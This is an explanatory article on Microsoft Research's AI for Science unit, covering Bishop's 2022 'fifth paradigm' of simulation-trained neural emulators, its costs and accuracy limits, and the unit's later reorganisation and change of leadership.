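# Microsoft Research AI for Science: its founding in 2022, its rationale and its record

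## What did Microsoft launch in July 2022?

Microsoft Research AI for Science is a unit of Microsoft's research division that applies deep learning, the technique behind today's chatbots and image generators, to problems in physics, chemistry and biology. Christopher Bishop, a British physicist turned computer scientist, announced it on 7 July 2022 in a post on the company's research blog, *AI4Science to empower the fifth paradigm of scientific discovery*. Bishop had directed Microsoft Research Cambridge, in England, since 2015 and left that job to lead the new unit. The unit was first called AI4Science, a label that conferences and laboratories already used for the whole field, as the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum noted in *Supercomputer Emulator*, an interview with Bishop published on 29 August 2022.

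In the announcement, Bishop described a team spread across the United Kingdom, China and the Netherlands; a laboratory in Berlin came later. Its members specialised in fields including machine learning, quantum physics, computational chemistry, molecular biology, fluid dynamics and software engineering. Their job was to bring about what Bishop called a "fifth paradigm" of scientific discovery, in which researchers train neural networks on the output of simulations and then use the networks in place of the simulations, with a fraction of the computation. Bishop expected deep learning to transform the natural sciences over the coming decade. The hoped-for products included better drugs, battery materials, electrodes for hydrogen fuel cells and substances that capture carbon dioxide from the air. Bishop gave two examples of work already under way, a software package for modelling molecules and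 a drug-design project with the Swiss company Novartis.

On 20 October 2023, Microsoft Research made a small edit to the July 2022 post, removing information about its Amsterdam laboratory and noting that the details had since changed. The edited post still names the Netherlands. It is good evidence for the unit's purpose and the countries it started in, but a poor guide to how Microsoft first presented the Dutch part of the unit.

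### Deep learning, simulation and Jim Gray's four paradigms

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training it means running it on examples and adjusting those numbers until its outputs are close to the right answers. Deep learning uses networks with many layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. This lets the network learn from data what a programmer would otherwise have to specify.

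Physicists write most laws of nature as differential equations, which describe how a quantity such as pressure or temperature changes across space and time. Scientists can solve these equations by hand only in simple cases. For the rest, they write a program, called a simulator, that divides the problem into small steps and solves them numerically. At each time step, a typical simulation calculates how physical forces act on the thing being studied, such as atoms, clouds or galaxies, according to JPT, the magazine of the Society of Petroleum Engineers. Weather services have made forecasts this way for decades, using supercomputers to solve the equations of fluid flow for the Earth's atmosphere. Simulation is expensive because each new question requires another run, which uses more electricity, as Bishop told IEEE Spectrum.

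Bishop's "fifth" paradigm follows four described by Jim Gray, a Turing Award winner who spent the last part of his career at Microsoft. Gray set them out on 11 January 2007 in a talk to a computing board of the US National Research Council, and went missing at sea seventeen days later. Three colleagues at Microsoft Research edited the transcript and put it at the front of *The Fourth Paradigm* (Hey, Tansley and Tolle, 2009), a book of essays dedicated to Gray. Bishop co-wrote one of the essays, on the use of data in healthcare.

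According to Gray, science was at first empirical, and people described what they observed in nature. Bishop illustrates this stage with someone who drops a big rock and a small rock together and finds that they land at the same moment. Over the last few hundred years a theoretical branch developed, with general laws such as Newton's laws of motion. For many problems the theoretical models then became too complicated to solve by hand, and over the last few decades scientists turned to computer simulations, as in weather forecasting. Gray called this the computational branch.

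The fourth paradigm is data-intensive science, and Gray's favourite example was astronomy. "People now do not actually look through telescopes," Gray said; the instrument sends its readings to a data centre, software processes them, and the astronomer sees the result fairly late. Gray had spent about ten years with astronomers and was struck by how much of their money went on software. A telescope might cost 15 to 20 million dollars and need 20 to 50 people to run it, while thousands of others wrote the code to process its data. At the Sloan Digital Sky Survey, a project to map the sky, software cost more than the equipment. The talk was essentially an appeal for funds for better tools to capture, organise and analyse data, and for a way to publish the data along with the papers.

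"Paradigm" here means a way of working, and a new one does not replace the old ones. Bishop wrote in the launch post that the four coexist and complement one another. He has since called the first, experiment, the most important, because experiments ultimately determine what is true.

Bishop defines the fourth paradigm more narrowly than Gray, as the analysis of data from observation and experiment. In Gray's talk, as printed by Hey and colleagues, the data come from either instruments or simulations. Read literally, Gray's definition already covers a neural network that learns from a simulator's output, which bears on whether science needs a fifth paradigm.

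### From fusion research to the Cambridge laboratory

Bishop came to the subject from physics. According to his Microsoft Research biography, he took a degree in physics at Oxford and a doctorate at Edinburgh, with a thesis on quantum field theory, the mathematical framework of particle physics. He wanted to do something more practical, so he joined the theoretical physicists at Culham Laboratory, the centre of Britain's research on nuclear fusion. Fusion researchers try to generate energy as the sun does, by heating hydrogen until its nuclei merge. Bishop worked on the theory of plasma, the hot gas this heating produces, and stayed for about eight years.

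A paper by Geoffrey Hinton, later a Nobel laureate, and two colleagues changed Bishop's direction. It described back-propagation, a method that works out how much each adjustable number in a neural network contributes to the network's error, which makes it practical to train networks of more than one layer. Bishop told the story in a Microsoft Research podcast (2018). He had never cared for ordinary computing, in which a person tells the machine what to do step by step, but a machine that learned from experience appealed to him. He persuaded his boss to buy him a workstation, taught himself to program, and tried the networks on measurements from the world's largest fusion experiment, the Joint European Torus at Culham. Hardly anyone else in fusion had such a tool, and Bishop published a string of papers using it.

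One of these projects, on controlling the plasma in a tokamak, bears directly on what he founded thirty years later. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that holds plasma with magnetic fields, and its operators have to correct those fields continually to maintain the plasma's position and shape. An equation relates the fields to the plasma's shape, but solving it for a single configuration took several minutes on a fast workstation of the time, far too long for real-time control. Bishop's group solved it in advance for more than 2,000 configurations and trained a small neural network on the solutions. *Real-Time Control of a Tokamak Plasma Using Neural Networks* (Bishop, Haynes and colleagues, 1994) reported the first use of neural networks for real-time feedback control of a high-temperature tokamak plasma. Bishop now counts this work as an early case of the fifth paradigm.

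By then Bishop had decided to leave physics. He headed a centre for applied neurocomputing at AEA Technology, then took a chair at Aston University in Birmingham, where he set up a research group on neural computing. He published two textbooks, *Neural Networks for Pattern Recognition* in 1995 and *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* in 2006. He told IEEE Spectrum that he had been "kind of 25 years early" in applying neural networks to science.

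Bishop joined Microsoft partly by coincidence. In 1997 he organised a six-month programme on neural networks at the Isaac Newton Institute, a mathematics centre in Cambridge. The programme opened on 1 July, the day Microsoft announced that it would set up a research laboratory in the same city, its first outside the United States. The new laboratory's entire staff, the founding director and two deputies, came to recruit him. Bishop agreed, finished the programme, and started work the following January. He built up the machine learning group and led it for many years before becoming director of the laboratory in 2015.

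As director he decided which research the laboratory would back. In Microsoft's *60 seconds with … Cambridge Research Lab Director Chris Bishop*, an interview from about 2018, he called this the hardest part of the job. The natural sciences were not yet the obvious choice, and in that interview Bishop named healthcare as one of the laboratory's focal points. In the podcast of the same year he called healthcare possibly the biggest opportunity for machine learning. His examples were treatments tailored to individual patients and software that outlines a brain tumour so that doctors can plan radiotherapy.

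### The pitch to Kevin Scott and the size of the team

The move towards science seems to have come between 2019 and 2021. Microsoft announced its collaboration with Novartis in October 2019. In July 2021, in Microsoft Research's *Machine learning, molecular simulation, and the opportunity for societal good* (2021), Bishop introduced the physicist Max Welling as head of a new laboratory in Amsterdam. Their conversation was about simulating molecules with machine learning and applying the results to medicine and climate change, which is close to the programme Bishop announced a year later.

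Most of what is known about how the unit came about comes from Bishop. In December 2024, Eliza Strickland, a senior editor at IEEE Spectrum, interviewed him at a machine learning conference for a Microsoft podcast, *NeurIPS 2024*. Bishop said he had realised "three or four years ago", so in 2020 or 2021, that deep learning was especially relevant to scientific discovery. He pitched a new team to Microsoft's chief technology officer, who he said was very excited by the idea, and the company set the team up. He told Strickland that it felt like his career coming full circle. Bishop gave this brief account of his own pitch two and a half years after the launch, and he did not say what he had asked for or whether anybody at Microsoft had argued against it.

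The announcement included a supportive statement from Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. Scott called the unit "deeply rooted in Microsoft's mission" and said that it would apply the full breadth of the company's AI capabilities to new tools for scientific discovery, for outside scientists as well as for Microsoft. He thought the team could make extraordinary contributions to Microsoft Research's history of more than thirty years. His statement was typical of a launch, and he gave no budget, target or date. But a laboratory director's new project would not normally get a statement from the company's most senior technologist, which fits Bishop's account that people near the top made the decision.

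Bishop had been writing his third textbook, on deep learning, with his son Hugh since the lockdown of 2020. The new team took up so much of his time that the book went "on the back burner" until the excitement over ChatGPT led them to finish it, he recalled in Llorens and Bishop's *AI Frontiers*, a December 2023 podcast.

The unit was small for a company of Microsoft's size. IEEE Spectrum reported in August 2022 that it employed "dozens of people spread across several countries". That is the best figure there is for the launch, because Bishop gave none in the announcement. When the magazine asked him what AI4Science was, he played it down, saying, "All it really is is a new team that we're building."

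Only part of the launch was new. Researchers in China had already built the molecule-modelling package and won a competition with it, the Cambridge group had been working with Novartis for more than two years, and the Amsterdam laboratory had existed since 2021. In July 2022 Microsoft put these groups under one director with a common programme and advertised for more people. The "dozens" may well include many people Microsoft already employed, so the number is a poor measure of how much new money it put in.

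## What is the "fifth paradigm", and is it new?

Bishop's argument starts from a 1929 remark by the physicist Paul Dirac, who wrote that physicists now knew the laws behind much of physics and "the whole of chemistry", and that the only difficulty was that the laws led to "equations much too complicated to be soluble". The central equation in chemistry is Schrödinger's, which describes how electrons behave around atomic nuclei. Solving it for an arrangement of atoms gives the energy of that arrangement, and chemists can use such energies to work out whether a molecule is stable, how it reacts and how tightly it binds to a protein. As Bishop wrote in the launch post, scientists can solve the equation to high accuracy only for a handful of atoms. They have to approximate for anything larger, and the approximations become more drastic as the system grows. The results are still useful, and quantum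 chemistry is one of the largest workloads on the world's supercomputers.

Bishop's fifth paradigm instead uses the simulator to generate training data for a neural network. The trained network, which he calls an emulator, takes the types and positions of the atoms and returns the energy directly, without solving the equation. Bishop pointed out that the training data is "perfectly labelled", since every example comes with the simulator's answer, and that researchers can make as much of it as their computing budget allows. In 2022 he said the emulator was "sometimes" several orders of magnitude faster than the simulator. In December 2024 he told Strickland that it was usually three to four orders of magnitude faster, or 1,000 to 10,000 times.

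This definition of the fifth paradigm excludes much of the AI used in science, such as networks that learn from telescope images or laboratory measurements.

### What accuracy costs

Chemists classify methods by how fast the computation they require grows with the size of the system, written N. *Can machines learn density functionals?* (2025), a review of machine learning in this field, states that the computation needed to solve Schrödinger's equation exactly grows exponentially with the number of electrons, so adding electrons soon makes it too much for any computer to handle.

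Density functional theory (DFT) gets round this by working with the density of the electrons, which depends on only three coordinates in space, whereas the full solution depends on the coordinates of every electron. The theory is exact in principle, but nobody knows the formula for one of its terms, so chemists use approximations. According to *Are Neural Scaling Laws Leading Quantum Chemistry Astray?* (Lee and Dieng, 2025), the computation DFT requires grows as N³ or faster, where N is the size of the molecule. Coupled-cluster theory is more accurate, but the computation for its best-known version, CCSD(T), which chemists often call their "gold standard", grows as N⁷. Doubling the size of a molecule therefore multiplies the computation by about 8 for DFT and by 128 for CCSD(T). That confines CCSD(T) to small molecules in routine work, as *Coupled Cluster con MōLe* (2026) notes, while DFT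 is often not accurate enough for quantitative predictions.

An emulator changes this trade-off because a network trained on CCSD(T) data need not take more computation to run than one trained on DFT data. For this reason, Miret, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Energy & Force Regression on DFT Trajectories is Not Enough*, conclude that the most valuable goal is to emulate the most accurate methods. However, CCSD(T) data also take the most computation to produce, and most emulators of molecules are still trained on DFT data.

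Whether an emulator saves computing time depends on how often scientists use it. In an invented example, one simulation takes 10 hours of computing, researchers run 100,000 of them to make training data, and each run of the emulator then takes 0.001 hours. Making the training data takes 1 million hours before the emulator is used at all. The totals below exclude the time needed to train the network.

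| Queries | Simulator alone (hours) | Training data plus emulator (hours) | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,010 | none: 10 times dearer |
| about 100,000 | about 1 million | about 1 million | break-even |
| 10 million | 100 million | 1.01 million | 99-fold |
| 1 billion | 10 billion | 2 million | 5,000-fold |

The emulator is 10,000 times faster per query, the top of Bishop's range, but only 99 times faster overall on 10 million candidates, because generating the training data takes up nearly all the computing time. The method therefore suits work with huge numbers of similar questions, such as screening, and is little help to a scientist who has a few hard ones.

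Generating training data can take a great deal of computation. OMol25, a public dataset of more than 101 million DFT calculations on molecules, took at least 6 billion processor hours, according to Lee and Dieng, or about 60 hours per calculation. Once such a dataset is public, other groups can train models on it without repeating the calculations.

Bishop (2024) described a real case of screening in *The Revolution in Scientific Discovery*, a talk given that March. Microsoft's Azure Quantum team, a partner of the unit, searched more than 32 million computer-generated materials for a battery electrolyte that would use less lithium. An emulator trained on DFT results screened them more than 1,000 times faster than DFT, cutting many years of computing to 80 hours. Chemists at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, made the best candidate and built test batteries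 with it. Bishop did not say whether the 80 hours included the DFT calculations used to train the emulator, which is the most important detail for judging the time saved.

Bishop argued that speed is needed because so many substances remain unexamined. He cited estimates of 10⁶⁰ small molecules that might serve as drugs and around 10¹⁸⁰ stable materials, and called the second figure roughly the square of the number of atoms in the known universe. The usual estimate is about 10⁸⁰ atoms, and its square, 10¹⁶⁰, is smaller than 10¹⁸⁰ by a factor of 10²⁰. Neither a simulator nor an emulator 10,000 times faster can cover any noticeable part of such a space. Bishop conceded to Strickland that it "may not sound like much of a dent", but argued that the speed helps when chemists already have a promising molecule and want to try many variants of it. This claim is more modest and more convincing than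 a claim to search the whole space.

### Graphormer and the Novartis collaboration

Of the two projects Bishop named at the launch, Graphormer fits his definition and the work with Novartis does not.

Microsoft's researchers in China, led by Tie-Yan Liu, had built Graphormer, a package for modelling molecules, before the launch. It adapts the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, to molecules. In 2021 it won the Open Catalyst Challenge, which Meta and Carnegie Mellon University organised with NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. A catalyst speeds up a chemical reaction, often by holding molecules on its surface, and how strongly it holds them helps predict how well it will work.

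*The Open Catalyst 2020 (OC20) Dataset and Community Challenges* (Chanussot, Das and colleagues, 2020) describes how the team made the data. They placed one of 82 small molecules on the surface of a material and used DFT to calculate the force on each atom. The program then moved the atoms slightly and recalculated the forces, repeating this until they were close to zero. This procedure, called a "relaxation", typically takes hundreds of DFT calculations, and the team allowed each relaxation up to 144 hours on 12 processor cores. Competitors could train their networks on about 0.66 million relaxations, with 144 million intermediate frames, each recording the atoms' positions and energy. In the part of the contest that Graphormer won, the network received only the starting arrangement and had to predict the final energy in a single step. All the training data came from the simulator that the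 network was meant to replace.

Graphormer's average error was 0.547 electronvolts (eV), according to Microsoft Research Asia's *Graphormer wins the Open Catalyst Challenge*. The electronvolt is the usual unit of energy for atoms, and pulling a hydrogen molecule apart takes between 4 and 5 eV. On the dataset's standard tests, a program that always guesses the median energy is wrong by about 1.7 to 1.9 eV, so Graphormer had learned a great deal. But Chanussot and colleagues counted a prediction as practically useful only if it came within 0.02 eV of the DFT result, and Graphormer's average error was 27 times that. Microsoft Research Asia claimed, more modestly, that Graphormer could pick out the lowest-energy system 89% of the time in complex cases, enough to save at least half of the DFT calculations. That saving is useful but far short of a 1,000-fold gain, and it makes the emulator a filter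 that reduces the simulator's work.

The drug-design project with Novartis was called Generative Chemistry. In the launch post, Iya Khalil, who headed Novartis's AI Innovation Lab, said that AI could "learn from our past experiments" and find new patterns with each round of designing and testing in the laboratory. By July 2022 the collaborators had generated several promising early-stage molecules, and chemists had synthesised them for further study. Bishop assigns experimental results to the fourth paradigm, so by his own definition this was good fourth-paradigm work. So was the drug-design system he presented in his 2024 talk. It learned from the structures of small organic molecules, written as strings of characters, and he mentioned no simulator.

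Microsoft Research describes the unit as having "a focus on" fifth-paradigm problems, which leaves room for other work. Within months of the launch, however, its publicity was using the phrase more loosely, as a label for everything the unit did. At the company's Research Summit in 2022, a panel that included Karin Briner of Novartis discussed drug discovery and materials design under the title *The fifth paradigm of scientific discovery*.

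### Errors that come with the simulator

"Perfectly labelled" means that the labels match the simulator exactly, so they are only as accurate as the simulator. Miret and colleagues cite a comparison in which a common version of DFT was wrong by about 0.5 eV on how strongly molecules stick to the surfaces of transition metals. An emulator that reproduced this version of DFT perfectly would have the same error. The Open Catalyst competitors had to predict this kind of quantity, and Graphormer's error in predicting the DFT results was about as large. Different DFT programs also give slightly different energies for the same material, and a network trained on the output of one program learns that program's peculiarities as well as the physics.

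Bishop's answer in the 2024 talk was that experiment, the "gold standard", has to be part of the process. He is right, and the battery project did include experiments, but this means that the emulator saves computing time while the laboratory work still has to be done. The other remedy is better training data. Bishop told Strickland that Aurora, the unit's weather model, was trained on more diverse data so that it would do more than copy one simulator.

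Emulators can also fail on cases unlike those in their training data. Graphormer shows a mild form of this. *Benchmarking Graphormer on Large-Scale Molecular Modeling Datasets* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) reports that the model's error was 0.40 eV on systems like those in its training data, 0.42 eV on catalysts with new combinations of elements, and 0.57 eV on molecules absent from its training data.

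Lee and Dieng found a worse failure with hydrogen, the simplest molecule. They trained networks on up to 100,000 stable organic molecules, then used them to predict hydrogen's energy as its two atoms move apart. The correct curve has a dip at the natural length of the bond, but the networks predicted an almost flat line with a slight peak there. More data and larger networks steadily reduced the error on held-out molecules from the same collection but did not improve the predictions for hydrogen. Results improved with a second collection that included molecules with partly broken bonds. A good score on a test set drawn from the same source as the training data is therefore weak evidence that an emulator will work elsewhere.

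They then tried five published emulators that ranked as the most accurate available in September 2025, four of them trained on OMol25. These reproduced the hydrogen curve well but produced kinks and runaway values for other two-atom molecules, such as nitrogen and fluorine, although OMol25 contains two-atom systems with those elements. The last test was a pair of protons with no electrons. Like charges repel, so the pair's energy must be positive at every distance, but all five emulators predicted a tightly bound pair, with more than four times the binding energy of a real hydrogen molecule. Few chemists will ever need this calculation, and failing it does not make the emulators useless for ordinary molecules. But it is good evidence that they interpolate between examples and have not learned the law of electrical repulsion, on which the whole simulation depends.

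Bishop had answered this type of objection in the 2024 talk, before Lee and Dieng published. He said that no network can learn from data alone. It also needs built-in assumptions, called inductive bias, which scientists can draw from centuries of known physics. For example, a molecule's energy does not change when the molecule rotates, and a designer can build a network that respects this exactly. The principle is sound, but it does not guarantee success. AIMNet2, one of the five emulators, has an explicit term for electrical forces, yet it failed the two-proton test along with the others. Bishop had been cautious at the launch, when he wrote that there was "a long way to go" before emulators were fast, robust and general enough for mainstream use.

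### Emulators before the fifth paradigm

For decades, engineers have replaced computationally demanding simulations with faster approximations called surrogate models. Bishop's own fusion controller relied on one. *A Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Equilibrium Control*, by Bishop, Cox and colleagues (1992), set out the plan for the controller two years before the group reported success. With the network running in special hardware, the group could control the plasma on a sub-millisecond timescale, according to *On-line control of the COMPASS-D tokamak using a neural network*, by Windsor, Haynes and colleagues.

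Deep-learning versions of the idea were also public before 2022. In 2019 the US Department of Energy held a series of meetings on AI for science, where participants expected "AI surrogate models" among other developments, according to the OECD's *Artificial intelligence for science and engineering*. In 2020 Chanussot and colleagues explicitly proposed training efficient models on data from computationally demanding ones such as DFT. They also supplied the data on which Graphormer won its prize.

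In the launch post, Bishop wrote that this way of using deep learning had emerged "over the last year or two". In 2024 he told Strickland that the idea "goes back a long way". In his view, deep learning had since greatly widened the range of problems to which the idea applied. He thought it deserved to count as a paradigm because it was "so pervasive and so ubiquitous".

That argument rests on how widely scientists use the method, whereas Gray, in the talk that Hey and colleagues printed, separated the fourth paradigm from the third because its "techniques and technologies" were so different. By that standard, the case for a fifth paradigm is weak. A chemist uses much the same software to train a network on simulated energies as on measured ones, and Gray had already counted simulator output among the data of the fourth paradigm. Others read him this way. The OECD essay puts data from both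 experiments and supercomputer simulations under the fourth paradigm, and *Deep Learning in Science* (2020) credits deep learning with much of the shift towards that paradigm.

Still, in practice, a scientist who relies on measurements is limited to the data that instruments can provide, whereas one with a simulator can generate new examples wherever the network is weakest. This difference is a good reason to treat emulation as a distinct method, but it hardly makes emulation equal to experiment or theory.

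AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the most celebrated success of deep learning in science. It also learned mainly from experimental rather than simulated data, using structures that biologists had worked out over several decades. When Strickland asked how he chose problems, Bishop said that the unit could use experimental data or generate its own, though he was "a big fan" of the fifth paradigm.

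### Other claims to the name

Other writers have used the phrase for different things. The best-known rival use is *The 5th Paradigm*, an opinion piece by the computer scientist Yannis Ioannidis in Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the main professional society for computing. Ioannidis wrote it after the 2024 Nobel prizes, when the physics prize went to John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton for work on neural networks and half of the chemistry prize went to two of AlphaFold's creators. He argued that these two surprises formed a pattern and that science had entered a fifth paradigm of "AI-driven science". He did not mention emulators, and he treated AlphaFold as a prime example of the new paradigm, while Bishop's definition leaves it in the old one. The prizes are strong evidence that scientists value AI, but they do not show that AI amounts to one new way of working.

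In an essay for Long Now, a foundation that promotes long-term thinking, Nina Miolane writes that scientists will enter a "fifth era of science" once they learn to steer AI well, knowing when to trust it and when to correct it. *Agent4S* (2025) goes further and dismisses AI for science, in the usual sense, as an analytical tool within the current paradigm. It describes the "true Fifth Scientific Paradigm" as the use of agents built on large language models to automate the entire research process, ending in autonomous "AI Scientists" that collaborate with one another.

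Bishop's version is the narrowest of these and the easiest to test, because it specifies what the network must learn from. That requirement also excludes AlphaFold and the unit's own work with Novartis.

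## How was the unit organised, and what has changed since?

Bishop ran AI for Science from Cambridge, and senior scientists led the teams in other countries. The teams in Amsterdam and China predated the unit, and the Berlin team joined after the launch. By the end of 2025 the unit listed sites in only three European countries, and it had a new head.

### Cambridge, Amsterdam, China and Berlin

The Cambridge team brought the drug-design project with Novartis. In Amsterdam, Microsoft had hired Max Welling, a former vice-president at the chip designer Qualcomm. He started in September 2021 and kept his professorship, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Max Welling will lead new Microsoft Research Lab in Amsterdam* (2021). His satellite laboratory was to work on molecular simulation with researchers in Cambridge and Beijing, so three of the unit's sites had a joint programme before the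 unit existed.

Welling started the laboratory with Rianne van den Berg. Paola Gori Giorgi, a professor of theoretical chemistry at VU Amsterdam, managed one of the laboratory's teams. Describing its work in an interview with Amsterdam Science Park (2022), she called the data-driven approach "a bit the old idea" and described the new one in much the same terms as Bishop's fifth paradigm.

Gori Giorgi also said this work might suit a company because university researchers compete with one another for grants, while Microsoft Research rewarded large joint projects, including ones too big for a university. Her colleagues published papers, went to conferences and liked to release their data, and part of their job was to build Microsoft's reputation in the field. The laboratory also paid for doctoral students at both Amsterdam universities. The interview was friendly and was published by the science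 park that the laboratory was about to join, but few people have described the unit's working life from the inside.

Tie-Yan Liu led the team in China. He had spent about two decades at Microsoft Research Asia, where he ran AI research. His biography, Microsoft Research's *Tie-Yan Liu*, credits him with co-founding the unit and calls it Microsoft's first "mission-driven global laboratory". At least some of his staff came with him from Microsoft Research Asia. One was a senior researcher who had worked in its machine learning group, according to Microsoft Research's *Chang Liu*.

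Besides Graphormer, Liu's team built a drug-design program and a language model for biomedical papers. The team used the program with the Global Health Drug Discovery Institute and the Gates Foundation to design candidate drugs for tuberculosis and coronaviruses. The language model learned from text, so it falls outside the fifth paradigm.

Bishop announced the Berlin laboratory in a video, *AI4Science in Conversation*, with its first recruit, Frank Noé. Noé joined as a partner research manager and later won the Hirschfelder Prize, an American award in theoretical chemistry.

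The project to improve DFT is the clearest example of work across the sites. Microsoft Research's Chinese-language news page, *新闻与深度文章*, lists four people as signing the 2025 post that announced the project's main result. Van den Berg and Gori Giorgi worked in Amsterdam, Jan Hermann in Berlin and Bishop in Cambridge.

The unit was more selective about outside partners. Microsoft Research said in its FAQ that it wanted "a small number of highly strategic relationships", such as the one with Novartis, and would pursue very few of the enquiries it received.

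### What Microsoft cut from the launch post

Microsoft Research cut the passage about Amsterdam from the launch post in October 2023. The Chinese version, *科学智能（AI4Science）赋能科学发现的第五范式* (2022), still includes it, although the company modified that version as late as September 2024.

In that passage, Bishop wrote that the Dutch team was growing and that Welling had joined it. He announced that the laboratory would move into Matrix One, a building under construction at Amsterdam Science Park, close to the University of Amsterdam and VU Amsterdam. The laboratory would work with both universities, partly by training doctoral students jointly. The Chinese version is not an exact translation (it omits fluid dynamics from the team's specialisms, for instance), so the English wording may have differed, but there is little doubt that the passage covered these points.

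Welling led the laboratory until the autumn of 2023, according to the Dutch trade magazine Computable. It is unclear whether Microsoft moved into the building. In December 2022 Gori Giorgi had visited it and was looking forward to moving in. Its architects, MVRDV, finished it in 2023. Their *Matrix ONE* lists Qualcomm and several smaller companies as tenants but not Microsoft, though the list may be incomplete. The laboratory stayed open, and more than two years after the edit the unit still listed 11 people in the Netherlands.

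Welling later founded CuspAI with the chemist Chad Edwards. The company is building an AI search engine for new materials, much the same problem his former colleagues work on, and uses molecular simulation among other methods. It has offices in Amsterdam, Cambridge and Berlin, the same three cities as Microsoft's unit.

It is less clear when Welling left Microsoft than when he stopped running the laboratory. Computable still described him as a distinguished scientist in the unit when it reported on CuspAI's new advisers. A 2025 biography from Deep Learning Indaba, which organises a yearly machine learning meeting in Africa, lists Microsoft among his previous employers, so he had left by 2025 at the latest. In March 2026 he won a national prize for work that included his research at the University of Amsterdam and his part in founding CuspAI, according to the university's *Dutch AI Award for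 Max Welling* (2026).

### The end of the Chinese and American sites

A copy of the unit's page that Microsoft Research saved in June 2024 lists six locations. The version it last modified on 16 December 2025 mentions only the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Germany, and comes with a list of 38 staff, sorted by country.

| Country | Cities listed in June 2024 | Staff on the later list |
|---|---|---|
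| United Kingdom | Cambridge | 20 |
| Netherlands | Amsterdam | 11 |
| Germany | Berlin | 7 |
| China | Beijing, Shanghai | 0 |
| United States | Redmond | 0 |

The list may omit people without a public profile, so 38 is a rough figure. It is consistent with the "dozens" that IEEE Spectrum reported in 2022, although the unit had since opened one site and lost three.

The unit's subject matter also narrowed to chemistry, materials and molecular biology. In 2022 Bishop had offered weather, colliding galaxies and fusion reactors as examples. In June 2024 the unit's page still listed fluid dynamics, the physics behind weather forecasts, among the team's specialisms. By December 2025 the page no longer mentioned it and listed four projects: DFT, materials, biomolecules and small molecules. There was still a link to try Aurora, the unit's weather model, but no weather project was listed. The staff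 list also omits Megan Stanley and Wessel Bruinsma, whom Microsoft Research had credited on its news item about Aurora's paper in *Nature*.

The Chinese team was still active in the autumn of 2024. On 17 October Microsoft Research published a profile of Haiguang Liu, a principal researcher in the unit. Other pages saved that month list Tie-Yan Liu as a member and refer to an "AI for Science (Asia)" team. Microsoft therefore removed China from the page within the following fourteen months.

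Several of the team's leaders seem to have moved together to a new institution in Beijing. Tie-Yan Liu is now president of Zhongguancun Academy, according to Wikipedia's *Tie-Yan Liu*. LabIndex's *ZGCA*, an entry in an online directory of AI laboratories, says China's education ministry and the city of Beijing founded the academy jointly on 13 September 2024. The entry places four more of the unit's former researchers at the academy or its sister institute, including Haiguang Liu and Tao Qin, who had led the unit's work in Asia. It also repeats a nickname for the leadership, "Microsoft Research Asia AI4Science 2.0". The directory names no author, so its details need better confirmation, though Wikipedia also lists Liu as president.

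Neither source gives the date Liu left Microsoft. The academy dates from September 2024, but pages saved a month later still list him in the unit. Staff pages are often out of date, so he may have left before Microsoft updated them.

Microsoft has given no public reason for the change. Relations between China and the United States are an obvious possible reason. In May 2024 the company offered to relocate some of its AI staff in China, and Lu (2024) reported in *Relocation of Microsoft’s Chinese AI Team Won’t Impact Related Operations in China* that about 100 employees received emails. But Lu did not mention AI for Science, and the profile of Haiguang Liu appeared five months later, so the link is only a guess. Microsoft also did not give up research in China. Microsoft Research's *News & features* page for the separate Shanghai group of Microsoft Research Asia was still online in March 2026.

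At least one researcher connects the old Chinese team with the European one. Guoqing Liu took a doctorate in a joint programme with Microsoft Research Asia, with Tie-Yan Liu as a supervisor, and now works for the unit in Cambridge, according to Microsoft Research's *Guoqing Liu*. The Redmond site was on the June 2024 list but had gone by December 2025, and no public source explains what its staff did or where they went.

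### From Bishop to Kruft

Bonnie Kruft now runs the unit as managing director. She was previously deputy to Bishop, a physicist who had become a machine learning researcher. For her doctorate in quantum chemistry, she used DFT to study metal-binding molecules and an enzyme of the tuberculosis bacterium. Before joining Microsoft she was head of data, analytics and AI for research and development at the drug company AstraZeneca, according to Microsoft Research's *Bonnie Kruft*. She managed large teams there, which supplied software that helped chemists design drug molecules and biologists choose which proteins to target. Her background suits the unit's four remaining projects, though there is no evidence that the change of leader caused the narrower focus.

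The handover took place between October 2024 and mid-December 2025. Microsoft still called Kruft deputy director in *From forecasting storms to designing molecules*, an October 2024 feature on its scientific models. By 16 December 2025 she was managing director and the only leader listed on the unit's page.

Two saved copies of the page for Bishop and Noé's video suggest a date near the end of that period. The page still listed Bishop as director on 14 December 2025, but by March 2026 it listed him only as a technical fellow, a senior rank for Microsoft's scientists and engineers. The copies aren't enough to establish the month, because a website can show an old title for months after someone else takes the job, and Kruft may have become managing director while Bishop was still director.

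Bishop has stepped back but is still on the unit's British staff list, and according to his biography he oversees a global portfolio of research on machine learning for the natural sciences. The biography also calls him "the founder" of AI for Science, while Liu's describes Liu as a co-founder. Both descriptions are fair, since Bishop pitched the idea and announced the unit, and Liu brought an established team and its best-known software.

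### Microsoft's reorganisation of 2026

The management above the unit changed too. Peter Lee took charge of Microsoft Research in September 2022, two months after Bishop's announcement. GeekWire reported that Igor Tsyganskiy replaced him in March 2026 while remaining the company's chief information security officer. Lee became president of Microsoft Science, which covers the physical, biological and medical sciences.

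That remit nominally includes everything AI for Science does, but Lee's own plans were narrower. He said that the new role would reduce his management duties and leave more time for technical work, and that he would start with "AI-enabled virtual patients, populations and labs". If he wanted less management, he is unlikely to have taken over several research laboratories, which is a modest reason to think that AI for Science stayed where it was.

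Lee held the post only briefly. He announced his departure from Microsoft around the end of September, according to Stiffler (2026, *Microsoft executives Peter Lee, president of Microsoft Science, and EVP Ryan Roslansky*). He told Fortune that he planned to advise the Mercedes Formula 1 team on AI (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft’s departing science president plans to join Mercedes F1 team*). Herrera placed his exit in a wave of senior departures that year, while chief executive Satya Nadella was refocusing Microsoft on selling AI and cloud computing to businesses.

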